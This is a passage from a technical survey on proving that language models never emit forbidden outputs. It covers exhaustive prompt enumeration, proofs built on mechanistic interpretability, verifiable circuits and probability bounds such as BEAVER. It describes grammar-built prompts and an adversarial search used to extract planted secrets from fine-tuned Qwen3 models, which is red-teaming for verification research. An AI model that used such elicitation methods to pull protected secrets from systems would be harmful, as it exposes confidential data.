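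A developer can ban a single token by changing the weights. Under greedy decoding without biases, replacing the token's output vector with the average of all the others is enough. This doesn't work for "cat", because blocking "t" everywhere would also remove it from other words. Whether "t" is acceptable depends on the preceding text, so a proof that the network itself never produces "cat" has to cover the layers that process that text.

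## Proving exclusion over a declared set of prompts

The simplest way to prove that a language model never produces a token under greedy decoding is to run the model on every prompt in the domain. This method needs no bounds on the layers and works for a model of any size, but it is practical only when the domain has few enough prompts to run them all.

### Counting the prompts

Take a small transformer with a vocabulary of 32 tokens and prompts of one to four tokens. The number of prompts is:

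32 + 32² + 32³ + 32⁴ = 32 + 1,024 + 32,768 + 1,048,576 = 1,082,400

A computer that runs 10,000 prompts a second finishes in under two minutes. If it stores the winning token for each prompt in a table, a program can look up several steps of output without running the model again, because a short prompt plus its winning token is another prompt in the table. From a one-token prompt, the program can look up the next four tokens. A token that isn't the winning token for any prompt in the table can't appear at any of those steps. To check for a forbidden string, the program follows each prompt through the table and searches the resulting text.

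With GPT-2's vocabulary, the numbers grow much faster:

| Prompt length | Number of prompts | Time at a billion prompts a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,257 | 50 microseconds |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 2.5 seconds |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 35 hours |
| 4 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 200 years |
| 5 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 10 million years |

Checking a billion prompts a second would take a supercomputer, because GPT-2 small needs very roughly a billion arithmetic operations for a four-token prompt. Prompts with the same beginning can share part of the calculation, but each still needs its own last step. Faster hardware hardly helps, since even a machine a thousand times as fast could not check all prompts one token longer in the same time.

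### Choosing a smaller domain

We can make the task feasible by restricting the domain to a declared set of prompts. The table gives four ways to do this, with examples using GPT-2's vocabulary.

| Restriction | Example | Prompts | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | any one or two tokens | 2.5 billion | almost every real question |
| Template | "The capital of … is", with one token in the gap | 50,257 | other wordings, and names longer than one token |
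| Grammar | four parts, with eight options for each | 4,096 | any phrasing its author did not think of |
| Fixed prefix | a given text, then up to two tokens of any kind | 2.5 billion | other beginnings and longer additions |

A grammar can describe long, natural prompts, which a length limit rules out. But each added part with eight options multiplies the number of prompts by eight, so ten such parts give about a billion. A fixed prefix resembles a deployed chatbot, where the developer writes the opening instructions and the user adds the rest, but users usually add more than two tokens.

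We can also declare a domain of small edits to one prompt. If a prompt has 20 tokens, there are about a million ways to replace one of them and about 4.8 × 10¹¹ ways to replace two.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) describes a wrapper that runs the model only on prompts in the declared set and returns a fixed, safe reply to all others. A proof over the declared set then covers every prompt that users send to the combined system. This would suit a form with drop-down menus, but not an open conversation.

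The domain should also exclude prompts that contain the forbidden string, because checking only the output cannot show whether the model disclosed a secret or just repeated it from the prompt.

### Planted secrets and 4,096 prompts

Feng and Stiller enumerated a domain of this kind for two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B (about 8 and 32 billion parameters). They invented secrets of 16 characters, drawn at random from 24 capital letters and eight digits. There are about 10²⁴ possible secrets, so a model that has never seen one has practically no chance of guessing it.

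The researchers then fine-tuned the models, which means that they trained them further on a small set of examples. Some examples linked each secret to the name of a fictitious project, and others showed the model refusing to reveal it. There were three versions of each model:

- level 2 trained refusals of direct requests and of questions about the secret's attributes;
- level 3 added refusals of requests for the secret in encoded form;
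- level 4 added refusals of harmless questions on related subjects.

Pairing each model version with eight secrets gave 48 pairs. The unmodified models served as a control and added 16 more.

For each secret, a grammar combined eight ways of framing the user's role, eight requests, eight output formats and eight kinds of contextual pressure into 8⁴ = 4,096 prompts, none of which contains the secret. The models used greedy decoding and could write up to 256 tokens. A program removed everything except letters and digits from each output and counted a leak if the remaining text contained the whole secret. It also decoded text in base64, a common data encoding. It would have missed a secret spelled backwards, which is a limit of how the specification defines a leak, not of the enumeration of prompts.

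The experiment recorded an answer to every prompt for all 64 pairs, or 262,144 answers. The unmodified models never leaked. Of the 48 fine-tuned pairs, 30 leaked on at least one prompt:

| Model | Refusal training | Secrets that leaked | Leaking prompts for each, out of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | level 2 | 5 of 8 | 2, 7, 23, 48, 137 |
| Qwen3-8B | level 3 | 0 of 8 | none |
| Qwen3-8B | level 4 | 2 of 8 | 7, 39 |
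| Qwen3-32B | level 2 | 8 of 8 | 1, 1, 20, 36, 139, 166, 281, 440 |
| Qwen3-32B | level 3 | 7 of 8 | 1, 3, 3, 6, 38, 224, 722 |
| Qwen3-32B | level 4 | 8 of 8 | 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 11, 51, 53 |

For the other 18 pairs, the recorded answers prove output exclusion over the 4,096 prompts. One of these pairs involves a model with about 250 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, which shows that enumeration depends little on a model's size. The proof no longer applies once a model is trained further. Qwen3-8B leaked no secrets at level 3 but leaked two at level 4, despite the additional refusals.

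### What a test that finds nothing shows

The complete record makes it possible to calculate how often a smaller test would have missed the leaks. Suppose that w of the N prompts leak, and a tester chooses B different prompts at random. The probability that the tester misses every leak is:

(number of ways to choose B prompts from the N − w safe ones) / (number of ways to choose B prompts from all N)

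The tester tries 256 of the 4,096 prompts, or one-sixteenth of the domain, so this probability is close to (15/16)ʷ. It is about 94 per cent if one prompt leaks, 64 per cent if seven do and 27 per cent if 20 do. The average over the 30 leaking pairs is 41 per cent, so the tester would expect to miss about 12 of them, mostly among the 13 pairs with seven or fewer leaking prompts.

Such a test would find no leak in about 30 of the 48 fine-tuned pairs, which include the 18 that never leak on this domain and about 12 that do. So about two in five of the pairs that appeared safe would leak. That proportion depends on how many of the pairs leak in the first place, and it would differ for other models.

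A random test that finds no leaks can still limit how many prompts might leak. If 47 of the 4,096 prompts leaked, a random test of 256 would miss them all less than 5 per cent of the time. A tester who finds nothing can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 46 prompts leak. This may be useful if users choose prompts from the domain at random, but output exclusion requires the number to be zero, and an attacker needs only one leaking prompt. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single leaking prompt, the tester would have to try 3,892 prompts, nearly as many as in a full enumeration.

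Using a rule to choose prompts, instead of choosing them at random, did not help much. Feng and Stiller tried a rule that favoured parts of the grammar that had already produced leaks. With 256 prompts, it typically found 28 per cent of a pair's leaking prompts, compared with an expected 6 per cent for random choice. But it still missed every leak for about 43 per cent of the leaking pairs, because the rule gives no guidance until the first leak is found.

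They also ran a search that could use prompts outside the grammar. It repeatedly altered and recombined prompts, favouring those whose outputs shared the longest run of characters with the secret, which is more help than a real attacker would have. Thirty pairs were tested by both this search and the enumeration. After 256 attempts per pair, the search had failed on 15 of them, but ten of those 15 leaked on at least one of the 4,096 enumerated prompts.

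The search also recovered one secret that had not leaked on any of the 4,096 prompts. A proof over the grammar does not rule this out, because the search could use wordings outside the grammar. But the wording may not be the only cause, because this pair was also the only one whose verdict changed when the researchers ran the 4,096 prompts in batches.

A tester who sees only whether each output leaks must try every prompt to prove exclusion. Suppose the tester has tried all but one and found no leaks. A model that leaks only on the remaining prompt would have given the same results, so the tester can't rule it out. To prove exclusion with fewer runs, we have to use the model's weights.

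### Strings that overwhelm a transformer

One method that uses the model's weights can cover far more prompts than anyone could run. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) considers prompts made of a fixed string s, followed by any text t up to a given length, and then a fixed final token q. It defines s as overwhelming the model if greedy decoding gives the same next token for every t. The definition includes q because the final token strongly affects the logits.

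The proof compares two numbers. One is the gap between the highest and second-highest logits on a single prompt of this form, which takes one run to measure. The other, W, is an upper limit on how much any logit can differ between two prompts of this form. The string overwhelms the model if:

W < gap / 2

For example, suppose the two highest logits are 9 and 5, and W is 1.5. On any other prompt of this form, the top token's logit is at least 7.5 and every other logit is at most 6.5, so the same token still has the highest logit.

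The main work is calculating W. In a model with one layer, the added text affects the final position mostly through attention. The algorithm finds a range for each attention score, then calculates the largest share of attention the added text could receive. If every score lies between −1 and 1, each fixed token contributes at least e⁻¹ to the softmax sum and each added token contributes at most e. With 50 fixed tokens and five added ones, the added text could receive up to 42 per cent of the attention. With 500 fixed tokens, the limit falls to 7 per cent, so the added text has little influence when the fixed string is long.

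The remaining steps turn this into a limit on the logits:

W = U × (A + M × E + E)

Here A is the most the attention output can change, and E is the most the final token's own vector can change. M and U are the largest factors by which the layered network and the output layer can magnify a difference. E would be zero with ordinary layer normalization, which treats each position separately. But Stambler and colleagues define a version that averages over positions, so the added text also changes the vectors of the fixed tokens.

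With n_fix fixed tokens and n_free added ones, the time and memory required are:

Õ(n_fix² + n_free³)

Õ means the formula leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. For 500 fixed tokens and 20 added ones, the expression in brackets is 258,000. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens.

### What the experiments covered

Stambler and colleagues tested their approach on one model, a single-layer transformer with 512-entry vectors, which they had trained on news articles. Each fixed string had up to 500 tokens and consisted of random tokens, sentences from news articles, or the phrase "what is it" repeated many times. The final token was a question mark.

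The experiments used a second algorithm, which assumes that the added text is a reordering of a known passage rather than arbitrary text. The passage was a quotation from *Hamlet* or a sentence from *The Old Man and the Sea*. Reordering doesn't change the averages over positions, so E is zero and the bound is much tighter. The algorithm can also use linear programming to bound how much attention any order of the tokens could attract. The *Hamlet* passage has 26 words and punctuation marks, which can appear in more than 10²⁴ orders, so even this restricted domain is far too large to enumerate.

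The researchers found fixed strings that provably overwhelm the model in this setting. The bound changed little until the prompt reached about 180 tokens, where it dropped sharply, as it did again at about 350. The method can therefore work on a trained model, but these results don't establish how long a fixed string would have to be to overwhelm the model regardless of the other text in the prompt.

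### From an overwhelmed model to output exclusion

If s overwhelms a model, one run of the model shows which token always comes next. If that token isn't the forbidden one, the proof rules out the forbidden token coming next for every t it covers. The general algorithm handles one total length at a time, so to cover all added texts of up to 20 tokens, we would run the algorithm once for each length.

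Exclusion requires less than overwhelming, because we only have to show that the forbidden token never has the highest logit. We can therefore replace the gap between the two highest logits with the gap between the highest logit and the forbidden token's. Suppose the two highest logits are 9 and 8.5, the forbidden token's is 2, and W is 3. The string may not overwhelm the model, because the two leading tokens could change places. But the first token's logit never falls below 6 and the forbidden token's never rises above 5, so the forbidden token can't have the highest logit. The weaker condition is also more useful in practice, because it lets the model's output depend on what the user adds, which overwhelming rules out.

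To exclude a longer string, we repeat the proof for each generated token. Once the first output token is certain, we append it to the prompt, where it becomes the new final token, and calculate the bound again. If the proof succeeds at every step up to the length limit, all the added texts lead to the same output, and we can check whether it contains the forbidden string. In the experiments, the guarantee mostly persisted for the *Hamlet* passage after random or repeated fixed strings. With the longer passage, or with news sentences as the fixed string, the bound grew after a few tokens and the proof failed. The output might still have been the same for every order, but the method could not prove it.

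For models with more layers, Stambler and colleagues report that a direct extension gives bounds too loose to be useful. There is a reason to expect the effect itself to persist. *Hard prompts* are prompts made of ordinary tokens, and *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) includes a lemma about them for transformers with any number of layers. Suppose that two prompts share their first n tokens, then continue with different texts of m tokens that end in the same token. The lemma limits the difference between the model's outputs to:

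C × m / n

C is a constant that depends on the model. A long enough shared beginning makes the difference as small as we like, but a proof about a particular model needs the value of C. If C were 1,000 and the gap between the two highest logits were 4, ten added tokens would require a shared beginning of more than 5,000 tokens, about five times GPT-2's context length.

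## Shortening the proof by explaining the model or building it to be checked

A proof that runs the model on every prompt grows in proportion to the number of prompts. Researchers try to shorten it in two ways. One is to work out how a trained network computes its answers, then use that explanation to cover many prompts with one calculation. The other is to alter the network, or write a new one, so that a checker can verify it.

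### Compact proofs

The first approach began with Gross and colleagues, whose transformers output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. A compact proof, as they call it, establishes a lower bound b on a model's accuracy:

(number of prompts answered correctly) / 64⁴ ≥ b

They judge a proof by how high b is and by how many arithmetic operations it takes to compute. With no computation, b is zero. Running the model on every prompt gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. The researchers devised 102 proof strategies, including this exhaustive one, and applied them to each of their 151 trained models.

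An accuracy bound is weaker than a claim about every prompt. The calculation counts the prompts on which it can guarantee the right answer, which is the largest number. A bound of 95 per cent therefore still proves that the model never outputs anything else on 95 per cent of the prompts.

### How these transformers find the largest number

To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first used mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse-engineering the algorithm that a network's weights implement. They found that the transformers attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output.

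The attention score of a number depends almost entirely on its size, and rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1. After softmax, each number gets about 3.4 times (e¹·²⁴) as much attention as the number just below it. If a prompt contains 50 and 45, the 50 gets nearly 500 times as much attention as the 45. The remaining weights then raise the logit of whichever number got the attention. This copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one prompt in 7,000 contains nothing larger.

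A proof also has to bound everything this explanation leaves out. For example, the order of the numbers slightly affects attention, and the last number slightly affects the logits directly.

### From 16.8 million prompts to 87,360 cases

One strategy reduces the number of prompts to check by using the fact that attention adds up a separate term for each position. For example, the right answer to the prompt 12, 50, 31, 20 is 50, and a wrong answer scores higher than 50 only if a certain sum of these terms is positive. If the 31 adds more to the sum than the 12, replacing the 12 with a second 31 makes the sum larger, which favours the wrong answer. If the 12 adds more, replacing the 31 with a second 12 has the same effect. So if the model outputs 50 for both 31, 50, 31, 20 and 12, 50, 12, 20, it must also output 50 for the original prompt. The proof allows for the effect of position by assuming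 the worst order.

It is therefore enough to check prompts with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are 87,360 ways to choose a largest number, a last number no greater than it and a third number below it. The proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, one four-millionth of the number needed for the exhaustive check, and the average bound is 95.31 per cent. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

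Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation of how the model works. The model gives little attention to numbers far below the largest, so a proof can treat them as a group and assume that each does as much harm as the worst of them. It can also assume that the last number, whatever it is, has the worst possible direct effect. These assumptions reduce the computation to about 2²¹ operations, but they also lower the bound to 70.2 per cent.

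Even that bound depends on a trick for adding up worst cases. Suppose that a proof needs the lowest possible value of f + g, where y is 0 or 1 and each ± can go either way:

- f = 10y ± 1
- g = −10y ± 1

The true minimum of f + g is −2. If we minimise f and g separately, we get a total of −12, because f reaches its minimum of −1 at y = 0 and g reaches its minimum of −11 at y = 1. Moving the −10y from g to f before minimising leaves ±1 in each, so the separate minima add up to −2. Without this trick, the 70.2 per cent bound falls to 34.9 per cent.

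| Strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every prompt | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The last strategy saves almost no computation here because the models are so small. The computation it requires would grow more slowly if the vectors inside the model had more entries.

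The benefit is clearest for longer prompts. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, some of which find the largest of 20 numbers. Those models have about 10³⁶ possible prompts, and running them all would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is beyond all available computing power. The cubic proof took under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent.

### Why small unexplained errors add up

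The last row of the table shows the main obstacle to this approach. A model's attention scores form a 64-by-64 matrix, which is the product of four matrices. One simple pattern, in which scores rise with the size of the number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof that takes little compute calculates the main patterns exactly and bounds the rest, which looks like noise.

In the model studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. Neighbouring numbers differ by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is harmless. But calculating the 1.85 requires multiplying the four matrices, which the shorter proof is meant to avoid. Bounding the noise in each matrix separately and combining the bounds gives 43, 97 or 2,732, depending on the method.

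An error of 97 could cancel the advantage of a number almost 14 higher than another. The proof can therefore cover only prompts in which every other number either equals the largest or is at least 14 below it. About 40 per cent of prompts meet that condition, and other errors reduce the proved accuracy further.

The limits are so loose because they are calculated for the worst combination of errors. If we add 32 errors of size 0.1 with unrelated signs, the total is typically about 0.6. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 3.2, and each further multiplication can repeat the overestimate. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate in practice. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic guarantees about typical cases, which is close to what ARC wants for its AlgZoo networks.

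### Later work on explanations and proofs

Gross and colleagues studied transformers without the layered networks that normally follow attention. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to such a layer. Their transformers add two numbers a and b modulo 59, which means that the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 59. The layer has 512 ReLU neurons, and the researchers found that together they approximate an integral:

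∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs from −π to π, c is a possible answer, and k is a multiple of 2π/59. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in an estimate of the area under the curve. A program can use standard mathematics to bound the error of this estimate from the positions and widths of the rectangles. This takes time proportional to the number of parameters and doesn't require running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The result concerns the output of one layer, not the accuracy of the whole model.

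A proof attempt can also test an explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposed an explanation of networks trained on a family of similar algebraic tasks, and proofs based on it gave useful accuracy bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of those for which the proof failed turned out not to work as the explanation described. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for testing explanations, because more accurate explanations allow tighter bounds and simpler ones allow shorter proofs.

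All of these proofs required people to study a model and write an argument for it by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a trained dictionary that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one set of features. The description is inexact, so each layer adds a new error and may magnify the errors it receives:

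error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the error bound is 1.5 after four layers and about 410 after twelve. The researchers obtained meaningful bounds within single layers of a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, but none for the whole model.

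Much of the new error came from features that affect the same neuron at once. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for 30 per cent of the total feature strength at an average neuron. Penalising this overlap during training raised that share to 80 per cent but made the crosscoder's description of the model about 20 per cent less accurate. Less overlap should allow tighter proofs, but the bounds for whole models are still too loose to be useful.

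Other researchers have tried to prove only part of an explanation. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends observations about attention from one input to every input in a small region around it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits with similar guarantees. A circuit is a subset of a network's connections that produces a particular behaviour.

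Researchers use replacement networks to interpret language models. A replacement imitates one layer, but only a few of its units are active at a time, and each unit has a label that a person can understand. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated how far a replacement can differ from the real layer when someone swaps words in a sentence for synonyms. For GPT-2, the differences were large and grew in the later layers.

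Retraining one replacement to make it easier to verify reduced its bound by about 90 per cent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were proven to stay among the strongest after such swaps. This may be partly because GPT-2 is sensitive to wording: replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21 per cent of the time. The proofs also start from hidden vectors at the layer in question, because verifiers cannot yet carry a whole set of reworded sentences through the model.

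### Small circuits with four proved properties

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) takes the second approach and changes models to make proofs easier. The first experiment used a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens on two tasks, each with 128 possible inputs. In one, the model chooses a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a quotation. In the other, it chooses a square or curly closing bracket.

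Somani extracted a circuit for each task by setting all the other connections to zero. The quotation circuit has three connections and the bracket circuit has six. A solver then proved four properties of each:

- on every input, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program;
- changing irrelevant parts of the input does not change the choice;
- removing any connection changes the choice on at least one input;
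- changing each entry of the final hidden vector by up to 0.01 does not change the choice.

With only 128 inputs, running the circuit is enough to check the first property. The last one covers infinitely many hidden vectors, so it needs a proof. If the model has no final normalization step, the proof is a short calculation. Let m be the difference between the two candidates' logits, and let u and v be their output vectors. The choice cannot change if every entry of the hidden vector moves by less than:

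m / Σᵢ|uᵢ − vᵢ|

If m is 0.9 and the sum is 40, for example, the choice is safe against changes of less than 0.0225.

The reliability of this proof depended on the model's design. When Somani trained another copy of the original model, which used a normalization step, the verifier returned "unknown" for both tasks, even for changes of 0.001. A version without normalization passed for every change tested, up to 0.01.

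### A verified circuit in a model the size of GPT-2

Somani then tried to find exact circuits for the same tasks in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The best small circuit for quotation marks had 17 connections and failed on one of 512 new prompts. The bracket circuit was right on all 512, but only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. Somani therefore decided to build a circuit that could be verified.

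The model already used piecewise-linear substitutes for softmax and the usual activation function. Somani removed its 25 normalization steps, which raised its prediction loss by only 0.0087, then replaced two attention heads with short programs that compute where to attend from the tokens and their positions. Further training adjusted only the weights that carry information through these two heads.

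One of the two heads proved unnecessary, which left a circuit with three connections:

token vectors → first layered network → program head → logits

Somani verified the same four properties for this circuit on 1,280 prompts, half of which need a single quotation mark and half a double one. The whole check took 66.61 seconds. For each prompt, the program always reads from the same position, and exact arithmetic shows which linear piece each neuron uses. The circuit then reduces to a few sums, which the solver can check without searching.

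One limit of this result is that the original model did not learn the verified circuit. The modified model also does not depend on it much. When Somani disabled both program heads, the model still made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because the rest of the network already contained another way to do the task.

The proof also compares only the logits of the two quotation marks. Suppose the correct mark has a logit of 3, the other mark has 2 and the word "the" has 5. The verified property is true, but greedy decoding would write "the". Running the whole model on each of these 1,280 prompts would be an easier way to prove output exclusion on them, and the result would cover the full vocabulary. The circuit proof adds information about robustness and which connections matter.

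Finally, the solver found that the property fails on a short artificial input outside the domain. Somani makes no claim about other prompts, and the proof covers a version of the circuit that uses exact fractions, not the floating-point program that runs.

In another of Somani's experiments, a short program matched a different quotation circuit on every example in a dataset. But a solver compared the program with a small network trained to imitate the circuit and found a three-token counterexample: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark.

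### Writing the weights of a small network directly

It is also possible to construct a whole network for verification. Dennis Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, who is not the Gross of the compact proofs, had language models write the weights of small networks that choose actions. No training was involved. For whole numbers, two ReLU neurons are enough to express a simple condition:

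ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x − 3) = 1 if x is at least 3, and 0 otherwise

A language model can combine such conditions into rules and write the rules as a network's weights. In one case, the model received a requirement for the network to meet and a formal description of an environment, which listed the possible actions and the probability of each result. A program called Storm then followed the network's choices through every state the network could reach and calculated the probability that it would meet the requirement.

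Dennis Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on three environments. In all 18 runs, the first network the model produced achieved the highest probability possible for any policy. The models also produced networks that met a more complex safety requirement about fuel reserves in all six attempts. In one attempt, the language model edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions more closely. The network then matched 98.4 per cent of the list but no longer met the requirement. Storm detected the failure, and another round of editing fixed it.

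These proofs cover the whole network and, unlike most robustness proofs, its behaviour over time. They are possible because the environments have few enough states for Storm to examine. They also depend on a correct formal description of the environment.

### Transformer programs that cover strings of any length

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) replaces the network with a program written in C-RASP, a small language designed to express what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program reads a string from left to right, counts the positions that satisfy some condition and compares the counts.

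For example, a program can check whether square brackets match. It counts the opening and closing brackets as it reads the string, and records a violation whenever the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones. At the end, it accepts the string if it recorded no violations and the two counts are equal. It therefore accepts "" and rejects "[]]".

To verify such programs, Jiang and colleagues translate them into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, and use a checker called Kind2. It can establish three properties:

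- equivalence: two programs accept exactly the same strings;
- inclusion: every string that one program accepts is also accepted by the other;
- emptiness: a program accepts no strings at all.

Inclusion can express a safety requirement. If the second program accepts only permitted strings, a proof of inclusion shows that the first never accepts a forbidden one.

The proofs use induction to cover strings of every length, which enumeration cannot do. Suppose one program counts opening and closing brackets separately, while another stores only the difference. At the start, the stored difference equals the opening count minus the closing count. Reading either kind of bracket preserves this relation, so it holds after any number of brackets.

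Jiang and colleagues combined the checker with a search that learns programs from examples. For matching brackets, learning from examples alone produced a program with 99.5 per cent accuracy on test strings. When they also gave the search a correct reference program, Kind2 compared each candidate with it and returned a counterexample whenever the two disagreed. After 21 rounds, the search found a program provably equivalent to the reference on every string. The search and the checks took about 70 seconds in total.

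This method found a provably equivalent program for 15 of 18 test languages within its 300-second limit. It succeeded for 11 of the 18 on a related task, in which the program had to fit a set of examples and accept only strings that a partial specification allowed. No algorithm can decide these properties for every C-RASP program, so some checks may never finish.

The programs do not come from trained transformers. Existing translations into C-RASP work only for certain idealised transformers, and Jiang and colleagues know of no method for trained ones. Proving that such a program never accepts a forbidden string therefore proves nothing about a language model trained on the same task.

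### What each proof is about

The table compares the main results by the object that each proof covers.

| Work | Object of the proof | Inputs covered | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | a whole trained transformer | all 16.8 million prompts | accuracy of at least 95.31% on average, by the cubic proof |
| Yip and colleagues | one layer of a trained transformer | all 3,481 pairs | a limit on the error of the explanation |
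| Ladner and Althoff | the gap between a layer and its replacement | a region around one sentence | a limit on the difference |
| Somani | a constructed circuit in a modified model | 1,280 prompts | four properties of a choice between two tokens |
| Dennis Gross | a whole network with written weights | every state it can reach | the probability of meeting a requirement |
| Jiang and colleagues | a program | strings of any length | equivalence, inclusion or emptiness |

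To establish whether a network in use can produce a forbidden output, a proof must be about that network. If people use Somani's modified model or a network written by a language model, a proof about it is no weaker because the network was constructed. But verifying such a network as a replacement doesn't justify relying on the original.

A proof about a replacement model can apply to the original if we also know how much the two can differ. If no logit differs by more than δ on any prompt in the domain, and the replacement always gives the forbidden token a logit more than 2δ below its highest one, then the forbidden token never has the highest logit in the original. The same test is used for strings that overwhelm a transformer.

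None of these studies provides such a δ for the logits of a complete language model. Ladner and Althoff's limits apply to one layer at a time, and later layers can magnify the differences. A useful δ would therefore require either much more accurate replacements or a better explanation of why errors tend to cancel.

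## Bounding the probability when "never" cannot be proved

Under plain sampling, the claim that a language model never produces a given output is false. The claim may be true under other decoding rules but too difficult to prove. Either way, we can ask how likely the output is, as long as we specify which prompts the probability refers to.

### Three different probabilities

Let q(p) be the probability that a model gives a bad output to prompt p. People may mean any of three quantities by "the risk":

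| Question | Quantity | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a bad output for one prompt? | q(p) | searching the tree of possible outputs, or sampling outputs |
| How likely is it for a random prompt? | the average of q(p) over a distribution of prompts | sampling prompts, or estimating from the weights |
| How likely is it for the worst prompt? | the largest q(p) in the domain | enumeration and other proofs that cover the whole domain |

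Suppose a domain contains a million equally likely prompts. One of them leads to a bad output half the time, and the others never do. The average q(p) is one in two million, and the worst case is 50 per cent.

Under greedy decoding, q(p) is either 0 or 1 for each prompt, so the average is the share of prompts that fail. Output exclusion requires q(p) to be 0 for every prompt.

### Guaranteed bounds for one prompt

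The possible outputs for a prompt form a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of a partial output (a prefix) is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, introduced a program that explores this tree and calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that the output has a required property. It repeats three steps:

1. Choose the unfinished prefix with the highest probability.
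2. Run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token after that prefix.
3. Check the finished outputs, and drop any prefix that has already broken the property beyond repair.

At any moment, the bounds are:

- lower bound = total probability of the finished outputs that have the property;
- upper bound = lower bound + total probability of the unfinished prefixes.

The program also discards very unlikely tokens to save time. It adds their probability to the upper bound, so the bounds remain correct.

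In a slightly simplified version of one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a shell command that lists all files, and the answer must not contain "rm", "chmod" or "/etc/passwd".

| Prefix expanded | Continuations and their total probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | ls 0.60, echo 0.15, cat 0.05, end 0.03; forbidden: rm 0.12, chmod 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| ls | -la 0.36, end 0.18, -R 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
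| ls -la | end 0.30, "." 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| echo | ~ 0.10, end 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| echo ~ | end 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The first run rules out "rm" and "chmod", which lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.83. After five runs, the probability of a forbidden answer is between 0.17 and 0.34. The gap of 0.17 between these bounds is the total probability of three unfinished prefixes, "ls -R", "ls -la ." and "cat", which could still continue with "/etc/passwd".

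Suresh and colleagues prove that expanding the most probable prefix first brings the probability of every unfinished prefix down to a chosen tolerance in the fewest possible runs, because a prefix is never more probable than the shorter prefix it extends. At each length, fewer than 1,000 prefixes can have a probability above 0.001, because their total cannot exceed 1. With a tolerance of 0.001 and outputs of up to 32 tokens, the program therefore needs fewer than 32,000 runs. However, the tolerance applies to each prefix separately, and thousands of improbable prefixes can add up to a wide gap.

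### What BEAVER certified

In the latest version of the paper, Suresh and colleagues test five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts for each of three tasks, and each prompt combined a request with instructions designed to provoke a failure. The required properties were:

- the output contains none of 3,294 leaked email addresses;
- the code does not match any of a set of rules for detecting insecure C or C++;
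- a classifier gives the text a toxicity score below 0.5.

Outputs could be up to 16 tokens long for the first task and 32 for the others.

For comparison, a second verifier sampled complete outputs at random and added up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. This method is also sound, but drawing the same output again does not tighten its bounds. The table shows the toxicity results, with average bounds on the probability of a non-toxic output. BEAVER labelled a prompt "risky" if it proved that more than 10 per cent of outputs are toxic, "safe" if it proved that fewer than 10 per cent are, and "open" if it proved neither.

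| Model | BEAVER's bounds (%) | Sampling verifier's bounds (%) | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.4–90.8 | 65.4–99.7 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.6–78.6 | 55.2–99.6 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.4–39.4 | 0.2–97.7 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.1–31.7 | 2.0–95.4 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.2–23.7 | 1.1–97.2 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

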